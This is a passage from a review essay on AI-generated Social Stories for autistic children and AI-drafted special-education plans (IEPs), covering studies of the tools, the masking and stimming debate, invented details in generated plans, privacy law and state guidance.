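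Two parents wanted the stories to show more dramatic consequences, such as injuries when a child does something risky. They had a point, since a story about roads leaves out the reason for the rule if it doesn't mention that cars can hurt people. But the injured child in an AutiHero picture would be the reader, and the family might look at that picture several evenings in a row.

### How the children reacted

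Parents reported that their children often smiled when the character who looked like them behaved well. When the undesirable path showed something embarrassing, the children were reluctant. Five parents said their child always chose the desirable path, and two said theirs always chose the undesirable one. Parents attributed these choices to a need to give the right answer or to the excitement of the bad choice, and most encouraged the child to try the other path.

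The reluctance and the one-sided choices may be related, though the paper doesn't connect them. A child who keeps choosing the desirable path may be avoiding a scene in which a boy with his face gets told off. If so, he is objecting to the story without saying so, and an adult who urges him to read the other path as well is overriding his objection.

At the end of the study, parents reported a positive change in 76% of the behaviours they had targeted. One child tried a new ride at the playground, another got over a fear of rain, and a picky eater asked for broccoli. These reports are encouraging but weak evidence that the stories caused the changes, because there was no comparison group and the parents had spent two weeks making the stories and hoping they would work. Many had also chosen a behaviour just after an incident, such as a child urinating in the bath, and some incidents of that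 kind don't happen again whatever the parent does.

The figure is also hard to interpret for the 18 stories about stimming. A parent who wanted fewer hand movements would report a reduction as a positive change, but someone who thinks the child needed those movements would call it harm. The researchers surveyed and interviewed only the parents, because they thought reliable answers would be difficult to get from the children, so there is no record of what the child who wiggled his fingers thought of his story.

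Parents also said that the stories had changed how they saw their children. In 82% of cases they felt that their responses to the behaviour had become more positive, and several were glad to have an alternative to nagging. One mother said she realized that "behaviors I used to simply accept could, in fact, be changed". This is a good outcome if she meant a dangerous behaviour such as running into the road, but it might have been better to go on accepting a harmless one such as hand-flapping.

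### The dispute over masking and stimming

Masking, which researchers also call camouflaging, means hiding autistic traits to appear non-autistic. It includes holding back stimming and putting on learned performances such as rehearsed small talk. Critics of stories like the one about still fingers fear that such stories train children to mask, and that masking wears people down.

Most of the evidence on masking comes from surveys of adults. In *Is social camouflaging associated with anxiety and depression in autistic adults?*, those who reported more masking also reported more anxiety and depression. But after the researchers accounted for autistic traits and age, masking explained only a little more of the difference. The researchers warn that the results can't be generalized to autistic children or to autistic people with intellectual disabilities. *The relationship between camouflaging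 and mental health*, by Van der Putten, Mol and colleagues, found the link in some autistic adults but not others, depending on their emotional state and autistic traits.

In *Experiences of Autism Acceptance and Mental Health in Autistic Adults*, 27 participants mentioned masking without being asked about it, and some described how it had damaged their wellbeing. These 27 were more depressed than the other participants, but the researchers found no significant difference in anxiety or stress.

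Evidence on younger people is scarcer. *The impact of autism on the relations between social anxiety, camouflaging, and depression in Taiwanese adolescents* suggests that masking can make social life easier for autistic teenagers but often harms them psychologically too. Masking may make teenagers anxious, or anxious teenagers may mask more, and the data fit both explanations. Only a study that follows people over time could distinguish them, and the researchers call for one. *The Relationship Between Camouflaging and Lifetime Depression* also faults earlier surveys for recruiting people online who said they were autistic and for measuring their depression only once.

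None of these studies tested what happens when an adult teaches a child to keep her hands still. The surveys asked about masking in general, which for an adult may mean decades of effort at work and among friends. They don't show that one story about clapping will make a seven-year-old depressed, but they make it plausible that years of such lessons could do harm. *Processes Associated with the Development of Depression in Autistic Individuals*, a research review, describes how this could happen. Masking takes constant vigilance, which is exhausting, and it can leave people feeling that nobody really knows them.

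Autistic advocates also argue, regardless of these correlations, that a harmless movement needs no correction and that people who dislike it should get used to it. The Autistic Self Advocacy Network, a US organization run by autistic people, opposes therapy that aims to make autistic people look non-autistic. Kapp and colleagues interviewed autistic adults about stimming for a 2019 paper whose title quotes one of them: "People should be allowed to do what they like". The adults said stimming soothed them or helped them express strong feelings, and they objected to treatments meant to eliminate it. AutiHero's designers cite that paper when they warn that controlling or punitive stories about stimming could put a child under stress.

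Pearson and Rose argued in a 2021 paper that masking is a response to stigma and shouldn't be seen as a free choice. *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (2026) draws on their work to propose an instruction forbidding models from advising autistic people to conform.

Behaviour analysts, the professionals most associated with changing autistic children's behaviour, reply that some repetitive behaviours can't simply be accepted. A child who bangs her head can injure herself, and one who spends most of the lesson spinning a ruler may learn very little. The analysts add that many clients have goals of their own, such as making a friend or sitting through a film, and that refusing to teach them the skills they need would also let them down. The ethics code of the Behavior Analyst Certification Board, the main US certifying body, requires practitioners to involve clients in planning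 and to obtain their assent where applicable.

Safety is a strong reason to intervene when a child bangs their head, and few advocates would object, but it doesn't justify stopping a child from wiggling their fingers. The two behaviours are easily grouped together. In *A Pilot Randomised Control Trial of Digitally-Mediated Social Stories for Children*, Hanrahan, Smith and colleagues (2020) list self-injury, aggression and repetitive behaviour together as "maladaptive" behaviours seen in schools. They go on to question the term, asking for whom a "challenging" behaviour is a challenge. They also ask whether it is really maladaptive for a child not to wipe food from their mouth, since an earlier Social Story had set out to teach mouth-wiping.

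The argument from the child's own goals is harder to settle. A ten-year-old who asks for help to stop flapping because classmates laugh at him has a real problem, and a story might help him in the short term, but it would not change how his classmates behave. Younger children are easier to influence. If a girl has read every evening that her friends smile when her hands are still, she may well say that she wants still hands, and it is then hard to tell whether the goal is her own.

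Because the evidence on both sides is weak, it makes sense to consider first what the change would do for the child. Changing a behaviour that injures her or keeps her from something she wants can justify some risk. If the only gain is that she looks more like her classmates, even an uncertain risk of distress is a good reason not to try to change her behaviour.

### Which requests a tool could question

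A story generator can't watch the child, but it can ask the parent a question before it writes. These are some possibilities.

| What the parent asks for | What the tool could do | What it costs the parent |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing only on the green light | Write the story | Nothing |
| Not wiggling fingers while reading | Ask whether the movement hurts or hinders the child, and offer a story that lets her keep it | A question, perhaps an unwelcome one |
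| Not banging her head when upset | Suggest professional advice, and offer a story about asking for a break | A delay, if the family already has a professional's plan |
| A picture of the child injured by a car | State the danger in words and draw the child waiting safely | A scene that the parent thought would work |

In the AutiHero study, 21 of the 218 stories were about stimming or favourite subjects, so a tool that asked parents about these topics would have interrupted them about once in every ten stories. This is a small burden if the parent can answer in a few words and carry on. It would be larger if the tool asked a question every time a request mentioned hands, because "clapping" also appears in a request for a story about a school concert.

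An outright refusal has more drawbacks. The parent has information that the tool lacks, such as that the finger-wiggling has made the child's skin bleed. She may also feel judged by a machine and turn to an ordinary chatbot, which might write the story without asking anything. A strict ban on advice to conform would also stop a teenager from getting help with a goal he had chosen himself. *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (2026), a study of autistic users' social media posts about ChatGPT, warns of "automated masking", in which the chatbot's phrasing replaces the user's own voice. It recommends "beneficial friction", a milder measure that in a story generator could be a question that makes the adult pause. Asking once and then letting the parent decide seems the better approach for stories too.

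The questions could come from how people plan these stories when they have time. *Autism Spectrum Social Stories in Schools Trial 2 (ASSSIST‐2)* (Wright, Blackwell and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest trial of Social Stories so far. Before anyone wrote a story, the child's teacher and a parent met a member of the research team to agree on a goal, with the child present where possible. Teachers often arrived with a behaviour they found challenging, and the discussion usually revealed that the child was distressed because she lacked social information that a story could supply. A teacher who types the behaviour into a model gets a story about that behaviour within minutes, without the discussion that might have changed her mind about the goal.

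A tool could at least ask what happens just before the behaviour, whom it bothers and what the child thinks is going on. Enkhjargal and colleagues found that practitioners using AdaptED Stories had relevant knowledge that the application never asked for. For example, it suggested talking to the child as a follow-up activity for a pupil who barely spoke. The researchers concluded that reviewing the finished text isn't enough, and that systems should let the adult provide this knowledge beforehand. They also chose practitioners rather than parents to create the stories, partly because parents' priorities can conflict with therapeutic goals. The teachers in Wright's trial show that professionals need to be asked these questions too.

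AutiHero's designers suggest that a tool recommend topics suited to the child's stage of development and show parents example stories that handle sensitive behaviours supportively. An example about hand-flapping might explain that some people flap when they are happy, and that the child can go to the quiet corner if the room gets too loud. The designers haven't tested these ideas, so it is unknown how many parents would change their requests after seeing the recommended topics or examples.

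### When a kind sentence worries a child

These questions would not have prevented the next problem, which arose even though the aim was sensible and a specialist wrote the text. *Digitally-Mediated Social Stories Support Children on the Autism Spectrum* (Smith, Constantin and colleagues, 2020) describes ten autistic children in England, aged 7 to 11, who were about to spend four days at a school summer camp. A researcher who was also an educational psychologist wrote each child a story about the part of the trip that seemed to worry them most. She then read it with the child on an iPad every day for a week.

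One story told a child that it was okay to miss family and dogs, and that other children would probably miss their families too. It went on, "This is called being homesick." The child said, "I don't want to feel homesick." The researcher deleted the sentence containing "homesick" and kept the rest, and the child was happy with the revised story.

The deleted sentence about feeling homesick was true, and an adult would probably have thought it helpful. But naming a passing feeling may have made it seem like a condition that the child now expected to get. Another child might have been glad of the word, because it would have given her something to say to a teacher at bedtime. A rule against the word "homesick" would therefore be no use, and someone had to read the story with this child and take what the child said seriously.

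Any reassurance can introduce a new worry, because it has to mention what the child might fear. "The doctor will be careful so that it doesn't hurt much" may be how a child first learns that it could hurt. Prompts for story generators often ask for a reassuring tone, as AdaptED's does, but without information about the child, the model may address fears the child doesn't have. The parent has to judge how much to say, because leaving out everything unpleasant also causes problems: a child who expects a painless injection will feel deceived.

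Pictures can cause worry too. AutiHero's designers chose a coloured-pencil style over realistic images partly because experts had told them that some autistic children become anxious when a picture differs slightly from the real object. But one practitioner who tried AdaptED said that some of her pupils respond better to photographs.

A model does make such problems quick to fix, but only once the parent knows about them. A parent can delete a line the child dislikes in seconds, which is safer than asking for a new version that may change sentences the child has come to rely on. The children in the camp study rated their stories after almost every reading, and none of the 48 ratings was negative. The problem with the homesickness story came to light only because the child spoke up. Smith and colleagues, like Hanrahan and colleagues, left out minimally verbal children. With those children,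 an adult would have to watch for signs such as pushing the tablet away or sleeping badly.

### What is known about children's anxiety

Preparing for something new is one of the main reasons people use Social Stories. Smith and colleagues surveyed 103 practitioners, and 89% had used the stories for transitions, new situations or anxiety. But an earlier review that Smith and colleagues cite put only 9% of the literature in that category.

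The camp study had promising results. Teachers' ratings of the children's anxiety fell from an average of 5.3 to 3.1 on a seven-point scale over the week of reading, and nine of the ten children improved. But the study had no comparison group, the teachers knew about the stories, and each child also received a week of individual attention from a friendly adult.

Hanrahan and colleagues controlled for that attention. They randomly assigned 15 autistic children aged 4 to 10 to hear either a personal Social Story or a poem, read by the same researcher every school day for two weeks. The teachers who rated the children weren't told which they had heard. Anxiety did not differ significantly between the groups during those two weeks. It was lower in the story group the week after, with a median of 2 out of 10 against 5, but the difference was no longer significant six weeks after the readings ended.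 At six weeks, the children who had heard stories were still closer to their behavioural goals. With so few children and so many comparisons, the lower anxiety in that one week could be due to chance, and the researchers acknowledge that many of their findings would not be significant after correction for multiple testing.

ASSSIST-2 was far larger, with 249 autistic children aged 4 to 11 in 87 schools in the north of England. The researchers recruited between 2018 and 2021 and randomly assigned whole schools to usual support with or without Social Stories. Trained school staff wrote the stories and were to read them with each child at least six times over four weeks. The main outcome was a teacher's rating of social difficulties after six months. Children in the story schools scored 1.61 points better, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 4.18 points better to 0.96 points worse, so the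 difference wasn't significant.

Parents rated the children's anxiety and depression on a combined scale. After six months, the score was 2.35 points higher in the story group, which is slightly worse. That difference wasn't significant either (interval from 1.37 points lower to 6.06 points higher). Wright and colleagues concluded that they couldn't recommend Social Stories for reducing anxiety or depression.

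The stories did help with the individual goals agreed at the start. Children in the story schools met these goals more often, and their average goal score was about one point higher after six months. The teachers who gave the scores weren't the ones reading the stories, but they knew which schools had them, so their expectations may explain some of the gain. The pandemic also closed most of the schools for part of the trial, which makes all the results less certain.

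The goal scores may still be the fairer test of what a Social Story can do. The scale used for the main outcome largely measures autistic traits, so a child whose goal was to get through assembly without tears could achieve it and hardly change her score. The scale also treats having fewer autistic traits as success, which autistic advocates dispute. The researchers would have preferred to make the goals their main outcome, but the funder favoured an established scale.

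Average scores are a poor guide to whether a story upsets the occasional child. Wright and colleagues recorded six adverse events, four of them in the story group. They judged one to be probably related to the stories and described it as expected. One probable case among 129 children suggests that serious reactions to carefully written stories are uncommon, but the count might not include a child who lay awake over one sentence.

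Evidence from dentistry is also thin. *Sensory-based non-pharmacological interventions for reducing dental anxiety and improving behavioural cooperation*, a 2026 review, found three studies of social stories. They supported using stories to prepare children and to improve toothbrushing and attendance, but none established that stories reduce anxiety during invasive treatment.

People wrote all these stories, and most of them had training and knew the child or had talked to someone who did. No published study appears to have measured children's distress after they read stories written by a model. The closest studies measured other outcomes. In *EMooly*, Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2024) had 24 autistic children and their caregivers try either a tablet game with stories by GPT-4 or a traditional method in a single visit. The game improved the children's recognition of emotions. In the AutiHero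 study, parents rated their children's engagement at 4.02 out of 5, but a story can engage a child and still worry him.

In *Effect of Personalized AI‐Generated Picture Books on Anxiety During First Dental Visits*, Ishitani, Tanaka and Ono (2026) studied anxiety in two toddlers in Japan who weren't autistic. DALL·E 3 drew each child visiting the real clinic, and each page had a few short, reassuring sentences. The parents read the book at home for a week before the visit, and the dentist followed the same steps as the book. Neither child cried. The parents' average rating of how afraid the children seemed fell from 3.5 to 2.5 out of 4, but they gave the "before" and "after" ratings together after the visit. One page calls the dental mirror "a magic mirror". The toddlers were curious about the real one, but an autistic child who takes words literally might wait for the magic and be upset when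 nothing happens.

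## Invented and generic details in education plans

Children rarely read their own IEPs, unlike Social Stories, so most can't point out a wrong reading level or a fear of noise that they don't have. Research on plans written with AI seems mixed. Students at Georgetown University found that two commercial IEP generators filled the gaps in short descriptions with guesses about the pupil. In another study, raters scored goals that teachers wrote with ChatGPT at least as highly as goals that teachers wrote alone.

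### What an IEP must contain

Congress created the IEP in 1975, in a law now called the Individuals with Disabilities Education Act (IDEA). Before then, schools excluded some children with disabilities and put many others in programs that taught them very little, as Bateman writes in *An Algorithm Can't Know a Child*.

A plan begins with the pupil's present levels, meaning what she can do now and how her disability affects her at school. The annual goals build on those levels. The plan then lists the teaching, therapy and accommodations she will receive, including how often, for how long and where, and states when the school will report her progress to her parents. If the reading score in the present levels is wrong, the goal based on it will be too easy or too hard, and the school may provide the wrong amount of help.

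A team has to agree on all this. It includes the pupil's parents, a special education teacher, usually one of her general education teachers, someone from the district who knows what it can provide, and someone who can explain what her test results mean for teaching. The pupil takes part where appropriate. The team reviews the plan at least once a year, and the school normally re-evaluates her every three years.

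In *Endrew F. v. Douglas County School District* (2017), the US Supreme Court held that a school must offer a plan reasonably calculated to let the child make progress "appropriate in light of the child's circumstances". State agencies apply this test when parents complain. In *IDEA Complaint Decision 25-085*, for example, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction considered whether a district had written and carried out such a plan in the 2024-25 school year. That complaint wasn't about AI, but the same test would apply to an AI-generated plan. A plan written for a typical autistic seventh-grader could meet it only if the plan happened to fit the particular pupil's circumstances.

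Schools must also carry out the plan as written. In another complaint to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction, a parent alleged that a pupil wasn't getting the 85 minutes of functional academics and 85 minutes of transitional skills required each day under the pupil's IEP. If a model invents a figure like that and nobody notices, the school still has to provide the minutes. A figure that is too low does more harm, because the child gets less help than she needs until someone changes the plan.

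In Government Technology's *AI for IEPs*, Andrea Harkins-Brown, who works on disability policy at Johns Hopkins University, described two ways of complying with the law. A document complies procedurally if it has all the required parts, and substantively if it reflects what the child needs. She hopes AI can help with the procedural work, so that teams have more time for the child. The risk is that a model fills in every heading well enough that the draft looks finished, even if much of what it states about the child is a guess.

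### How the Georgetown students tested two generators

MagicSchool and Playground IEP offer software that writes all or part of an IEP from a few typed details. Five Georgetown students tested them for a study of how ready education companies were for a Colorado law against discrimination by AI. *From Chalkboards to Algorithms* (Smith, Obinna and colleagues, 2025) describes the methods and gives most of the numbers. A shorter report by Mian and Obinna, *Schools Using AI Large Language Models to Meet Special Needs of Students*, has more examples of the generated text but almost no rates.

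The team wrote 20 prompts, each describing an invented pupil with a different disability. They then changed only the pupil's sex, race, grade or religion, and generated 200 plans in all. Two reviewers independently coded the plans' content, with a reliability of 87%. The team also repeated some prompts word for word and sent some blank prompts.

The team generated 200 plans from 20 prompts. Covering every combination of two sexes, three racial groups, three grade bands and four religions would take 72 prompts, so they can't have covered most of the combinations. They also used product demos, invented pupils and unedited drafts, so the results show what a hurried teacher might get from a short description. A careful teacher might correct much of it.

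MagicSchool passes each task to one or more models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. To identify Playground's models, the team relied on a page of code from a hackathon (a short programming contest) that listed ChatGPT and Llama 2. Neither report gives model versions. The tests took place no later than May 2025, and both products have probably changed since.

### Details that nobody supplied

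When the prompt described an autistic pupil, MagicSchool added difficulties with social communication, sensory problems and trouble with transitions, none of which the team had mentioned. The model presumably added them because all three are common in autistic children.

The two reports judge the added traits differently. Mian and Obinna list them as a problem, while the longer report credits MagicSchool with autism plans that "correctly emphasize" social communication, sensory processing and routines. Both judgments are reasonable, because a team should ask about these traits for any autistic child but needs evidence before stating in a plan that a particular child has them.

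Playground's guesses were easier to spot than the traits MagicSchool added, which were not marked as guesses. When the team sent Playground ten prompts containing only a space, it produced goals instead of asking for information. One response began "Let's assume the grade level is 5th grade" and chose self-regulation as the topic. Playground's generator for behaviour intervention plans gave an unnamed 16-year-old the name Jordan and described another pupil as "a hypothetical 11-year-old Asian student". A teacher who reads "let's assume" knows that the grade is a guess, but she could lose that warning by copying only the goal underneath.

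Playground's design also made it hard to supply the facts. The tool limited the length of the prompt and made the teacher pick from preset goal categories. She couldn't correct part of the result by hand and could only submit another short request. During the testing period, the label above each draft changed from "AI response" to "original response", which gives a reader less reason to doubt the draft.

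To see how much a plan can assume, suppose a teacher asks for an IEP for a seventh-grader with autism who is struggling in class, and types nothing else. A model might write something like this invented draft:

> The student reads at a fourth-grade level. She finds it hard to start conversations and is sensitive to loud noise.
> By May, she will start a conversation with a classmate on 80% of opportunities.
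> She will have speech therapy for 30 minutes twice a week and may wear headphones in class.

Even "she" is a guess. The table shows what the team would need before it could keep the rest.

| Detail in the draft | Record it would need | What could happen if the guess is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth-grade reading level | A recent reading test, with its name and date | She gets books that are too easy, or no help with reading she can't manage |
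| Hard to start conversations | A speech evaluation, or observations in class and at lunch | Staff teach a skill she already has |
| Sensitive to loud noise | Examples from her, her parents or her teachers | Staff blame noise and miss the real cause of her distress |
| 80% of opportunities | A count of how often she starts conversations now | The goal is already met, or out of reach |
| Therapy for 30 minutes twice a week | A therapist's assessment and the team's decision | She misses lessons for therapy she doesn't need, or gets too little |
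| Headphones | A trial that she agreed to | She can't hear the teacher |

Suppose this pupil chats with classmates all day and falls behind because she can't follow long spoken instructions. Under the draft, she would get therapy for a problem she doesn't have and headphones that make the real problem worse. A parent would probably notice at the meeting, but parents often have less technical knowledge than the staff, and some will assume the school has tested their daughter and found something they hadn't seen.

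### Different plans from the same prompt

The Georgetown team never got the same text twice from the same prompt. Some variation is normal for a language model, but Playground's plans differed in more than wording. When the team repeatedly asked for goals for a 10-year-old Jewish pupil with ADHD, one plan gave him a quiet space for prayer and let him miss school for religious holidays "without academic penalty". Another allowed time for prayer and holidays as long as this did not affect his academic responsibilities. A third included no religious accommodations and had him attend a monthly cultural and religious discussion group.

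(The prompt didn't make religion a special educational need, and a public school that wrote a religious discussion group into a binding plan could face constitutional objections as well.)

All of Playground's outputs had the same structure, with an annual goal, three quarterly benchmarks and three activities for each benchmark. About 90% fitted one of three templates. Such uniform formatting can make the content look more settled than it is. A teacher who generates only one draft cannot tell that the next would have offered her pupil different help. If she generates several, she may keep the one that sounds best.

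The Georgetown study had no human comparison, so it does not show that the generators are less consistent than teachers. Two human teams given the same short paragraph would also write different plans. But teachers who know the pupil can explain why they chose an accommodation by pointing to something she did. When a model has only a short description, the differences between its first and second drafts are not based on anything about the child.

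### The 80% habit

The measurable part of a goal is often a percentage, such as answering 80% of questions correctly. MagicSchool used 80% as the target in 87% of its plans for physical disabilities, 90% of those for learning disabilities and 88% of those for mental health conditions. The prompts hadn't suggested any figure. Mian and Obinna report that Playground also used 80% in the vast majority of its plans.

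Whether 80% is a sensible target depends on the child and the skill. A pupil who already answers 78% of questions correctly would barely need to improve, while one who answers 10% correctly may not be able to reach 80% within a year. Some skills, such as crossing the road safely, need a target close to 100%, because a child who succeeds on 80% of attempts is in danger on one crossing in five.

Teachers also overuse the 80% figure, and specialists criticized them for it long before ChatGPT. The model probably learned it from plans and training materials that people wrote. Smith and colleagues note that the other 10 to 13% of plans had different marks, also without an explanation. This suggests that any percentage in a draft needs a baseline next to it, not only 80%.

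### Boys, girls and the language of deficits

The Georgetown team also compared plans for boys and girls whose descriptions were otherwise identical. In one pair, MagicSchool's plan for an autistic 13-year-old boy listed strengths in subjects "related to technology and science", while the girl's plan mentioned strong interests in specific subjects but named none. In a pair of plans for students with dyslexia, the girl's goal was to plan paragraphs with graphic organizers (diagrams for arranging ideas), while the boy's was to read grade-level texts aloud with 90% accuracy. The team concluded that the tool sometimes described boys in terms of achievement and independence, and girls in terms of support and emotional regulation.

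These examples fit familiar stereotypes, but the team's finding about repeated prompts weakens them as evidence. Suppose MagicSchool mentions technology in 30% of plans for autistic pupils of either sex. In a boy-girl pair, the chance that only the boy's plan mentions it is 0.3 × 0.7, or 21%. In about four of 20 pairs, then, only the boy's plan would mention technology, even though the pupil's sex had no effect. Ruling out chance would require generating many plans for each sex and comparing the rates, which the reports don't give.

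The evidence of an effect is stronger for Playground's social science goals. When the team specified that the pupil was a girl, the goals centred on women's contributions to history, and the plan seemed to say less about accommodations for her disability. A few tests with a non-binary pupil gave a similar shift towards the contributions of non-binary and LGBTQ+ people. Plans for boys didn't differ from plans for pupils of unspecified sex. The shift looks like a direct response to a word in the prompt, and a girl who needed help reading the textbook could get a history topic instead. Playground's plans showed no consistent pattern by race or religion.

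The team also rated how much each MagicSchool plan emphasized strengths and deficits, using a ten-point scale for each. Some plans for anxiety and Tourette syndrome were the most unbalanced, scoring 5 for strengths and 9 for deficits. Plans for physical disabilities, learning disabilities and autism scored 6 and 8, and those for complex neurological conditions scored 7 on both. The team thinks this pattern reflects social stigma about mental health.

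Each disability had its own prompt, though, and a prompt about anxiety probably described more distress to begin with. An IEP also has to describe difficulties, because they justify the services. "Experiences heightened stress", one of the phrases counted as a deficit, could help a pupil get support if it is true and the plan explains when the stress occurs. It does harm if it is a guess from the diagnosis, because every teacher who reads the plan will expect the child to be stressed.

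### Teachers who wrote goals with ChatGPT

In *Enhancing IEP Goal Development for Preschoolers with Autism*, Rakap and Balikci (2024) randomly assigned 30 special education teachers of autistic preschoolers to write goals with or without ChatGPT. All the teachers received written guidelines on goals that are specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound, and the ChatGPT group also got a handout on using the tool. According to Government Technology, the 15 teachers with ChatGPT scored between 9.1 and 10 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the 15 without it scored between 5.5 and 9.2.

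The difference is large, and random assignment makes it unlikely that better teachers happened to get ChatGPT. The handout may have contributed, because it gave the ChatGPT group extra guidance. The paper came out in April 2024, so the teachers must have used a version of ChatGPT that is now more than two years old.

Teachers who used ChatGPT also wrote a higher proportion of goals about communication, social skills, motor and sensory skills, and self-care, while the others wrote more about behaviour and early academic skills. Teachers were randomly assigned to use ChatGPT, so differences in the children's needs are unlikely to explain this. Using it may have led teachers to include useful everyday skills that they tend to neglect. It may also have steered them towards the typical profile of autism, as MagicSchool did when it added communication and sensory problems to its plans. The scores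 can't distinguish these explanations.

An earlier study by Rakap, with novice teachers, also favoured ChatGPT and found that its goals better addressed the specific strengths and needs of autistic children. This is the best evidence that such goals are not generic, although a goal can suit autistic children in general without suiting the child it was written for.

In a study by Danielle Waterfield of the University of Virginia and her colleagues, 56 special educators from 22 states wrote goals from a pupil's profile, which covered the disability, past performance and areas of need, then used ChatGPT to draft goals from the same information. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two sets on six dimensions, including clarity, measurability and timeliness, according to Edutopia's *Staying Human While Using AI for IEPs* (2026). Most of the teachers thought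 the AI-generated goals were as good as a special education teacher's, or better.

A non-significant difference doesn't prove that the goals were equally good. If each teacher contributed one pair of scores, a sample of 56 would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so the study could have missed a smaller advantage or disadvantage for ChatGPT. Waterfield collected the goals shortly after the pandemic, when ChatGPT was new, and published the results in February 2025.

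As with Social Stories, raters may score a goal differently if they know AI helped write it. Neither Rakap and Balikci's abstract nor the press accounts of Waterfield's study mention whether the raters knew.

A small Greek study, *Enhancing IEP Design in Inclusive Primary Settings Through ChatGPT* (2025), tested a specified version of the model, GPT-4o mini. Three teachers used it and three didn't. The goals written with ChatGPT scored higher overall, but with only six teachers, the difference may be due to the teachers rather than the tool. The difference in quantity may be more telling, as the teachers with ChatGPT produced 271 goals and the others 97. Staff have to teach and measure each goal in a plan, so a tool that makes goals very easy to write can leave a school with more of them than it can deliver.

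### Why a highly rated goal can be wrong for the child

The Greek study and Rakap's earlier one both used the Revised IEP/IFSP Goals and Objectives Rating Instrument, which gives a goal one point for each of ten features. Two are about whether the skill is useful in daily life, and three about whether it carries over to other places, people and materials. Two more are about whether teachers and parents can teach it in ordinary settings, and the last three are about measurement.

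The goal about starting conversations in the invented draft could score close to 10 with small changes, because the skill is useful and applies almost anywhere, parents can practise it at home, and staff can count how often the pupil uses it. The goal wouldn't lose points for being written for a pupil who already chats all day, because none of the ten points depends on her records.

The teachers in these studies also gave the model much more information than the Georgetown team, which typed short descriptions and accepted whatever the model returned. Waterfield's participants had a profile of the pupil, and Rakap and Balikci's taught autistic preschoolers every day. ChatGPT may well help teachers express the facts they have as a clear goal, but invent facts when teachers leave them out.

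In a better test, raters would get the pupil's file along with the plan and mark every statement that the file doesn't support. None of these studies did this. A fair test would also include plans that people wrote without AI, because many of those are generic too. The software that schools already use offers drop-down menus of ready-made goals, as Blad (2025) reports in *Teachers Are Using AI to Help Write IEPs. Advocates Have Concerns*. Olivia Coleman, who worked with Waterfield on the goal study, is reviewing 1,100 anonymized plans written before consumer AI tools were available. She can often tell when one teacher wrote several of them, because the same phrases and objectives recur.

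Stacy Hawthorne, a former teacher, told Government Technology that her son's IEP once contained another boy's name several times. His teacher had more than 35 plans to write and had been copying and pasting. Using a language model would make that mistake less likely. But Hawthorne noticed the wrong name at once, and a parent is less likely to notice a plausible sentence about sensory needs that doesn't fit their child.

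### Time saved and pupils' records

Peetz Stephens reported in October 2026 that one district had used AI tools to halve the time it spent preparing IEPs. Casey Celeste, a special education teacher coached by Waterfield, told Edutopia that a solid IEP used to take her four to six hours and that ChatGPT has cut that by more than half. She first types everything she knows about the child except the name, including reading level, recent test results, interests and frustrations, then asks for a goal. This is close to the method that Yuan and Hart Barnett recommend, and it leaves the model few missing details to fill in.

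How teachers save time matters more than how much they save. Celeste spends less time wording and organizing what she has already observed. Another teacher could save as many hours by not observing the child, and the plan would look much the same. Waterfield warns against using AI to produce finished plans and expects teachers to keep revising the draft until it fits the pupil.

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) restricts what teachers can type into a chatbot about a child. It generally stops schools that receive federal money from disclosing identifiable information from a pupil's records without a parent's consent. Schools can share records with a contractor without consent if the school directly controls how the contractor uses them. A district's contract with a software company can meet that condition, but a teacher's personal chatbot account normally doesn't. Blad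 reports that teachers break privacy law if they put data such as test results into unsecured platforms.

Leaving out the pupil's name may not be enough, because FERPA also covers details that together would let a reasonable person in the school community identify the pupil. The safest way to give a model the necessary facts is therefore through a tool the district has approved. Mt. Diablo Unified in California has agreements with MagicSchool and Google in which the companies promise to protect sensitive pupil data, according to Michigan Public (2026). MagicSchool sends text to models from several other companies, so a district also needs to know what those companies may do with it.

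### What states and professional bodies advise

States disagree about whether teachers should use AI for IEPs. Georgia's January 2025 guidance advises against using AI for "high stakes" purposes such as IEPs, partly because parents may feel that the plan has little to do with their child. New York City's schools prohibit using AI for IEPs, according to a newsletter from the education company ClassCloud.

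Ohio is more permissive. The Ohio Department of Education and Workforce's *Ohio's AI in Education Strategy* suggests using AI for first drafts, measurable goals and ideas for accommodations, with a professional checking the ideas. Schools should tell families when they use it, and the IEP team still makes the final decisions. Ohio also suggests having AI combine several people's statements about a pupil's present levels into one. This could save a lot of time but needs care. If a mother writes that her son reads comics at home and his teacher writes that he can't read, a smooth summary could hide the most useful fact, that he reads at home but not at school.

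Ohio's advice is based on little research. Its list of uses cites three web articles, including Edutopia's *Using AI to Save Time and Reduce the Workload When Writing IEPs* (2024), but no study of whether the plans are accurate.

The Council for Exceptional Children, a US professional association for special educators, has published advice that falls between Georgia's and Ohio's. A speaker in its *How AI Can Empower Not Replace Educators* expects AI to organize data and draft initial documents, but leaves the decisions to people because "AI doesn't know the student".

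Coleman and Waterfield have turned this principle into steps. They recommend that teachers check the draft against the pupil's data, use a checklist for bias, tell parents and the rest of the team which parts AI generated, and keep a record of their edits. Marking the AI-generated parts is especially useful at the meeting, because parents would then know which sentences to question first.

Mian and Obinna propose changing the generators so that they produce bullet points that a trained person has to develop into a plan. This would save teachers less time, but a teacher would have to look up the student's reading level to turn a bullet point like "reading level?" into a sentence. MagicSchool, one of the companies that make these generators, currently just advises teachers to check for bias and accuracy, and it showed this warning only when a teacher first opened the tool. Its terms of service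 recommend that AI do 80% of the work and the teacher 20%, without explaining where the figures come from. Under any split, the teacher has to supply the student's present levels of performance, because no model can work them out from a diagnosis.

### Complaints and court cases

Courts have said little on this subject so far. Zirkel (2026), in *Special Education Legal Alert*, identifies *Wilkes v. Canyons School*, which a federal district court in Utah decided on May 14, 2026, as the "initial appearance of AI" in special education litigation. The school district had found the child eligible for services in kindergarten because of autism. The early IEPs worked, but progress stalled between third and fifth grade, and the parents objected to the IEP team's decisions for the move to middle school. Zirkel's description alone doesn't establish that the court ruled on a plan written by a model,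 and a district court's decision doesn't bind other courts.

Parents are also using AI in disputes with schools. Complaints about special education are rising, and some experts and educators suspect that AI is helping more families write them. Arundel (2026), in *What is AI's role in the special education dispute resolution process?*, describes the evidence as more anecdotal than empirical. In July 2026, a federally funded centre for resolving such disputes published a guide for parents on using AI. A parent could give a model the draft IEP and the latest evaluation and ask which statements in the plan the evaluation doesn't support. The model might miss some or flag others wrongly, but the parent would arrive at the meeting with specific questions, and the school would have to find the records that answer them.

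## Unequal advice: race, sex and disability stereotypes

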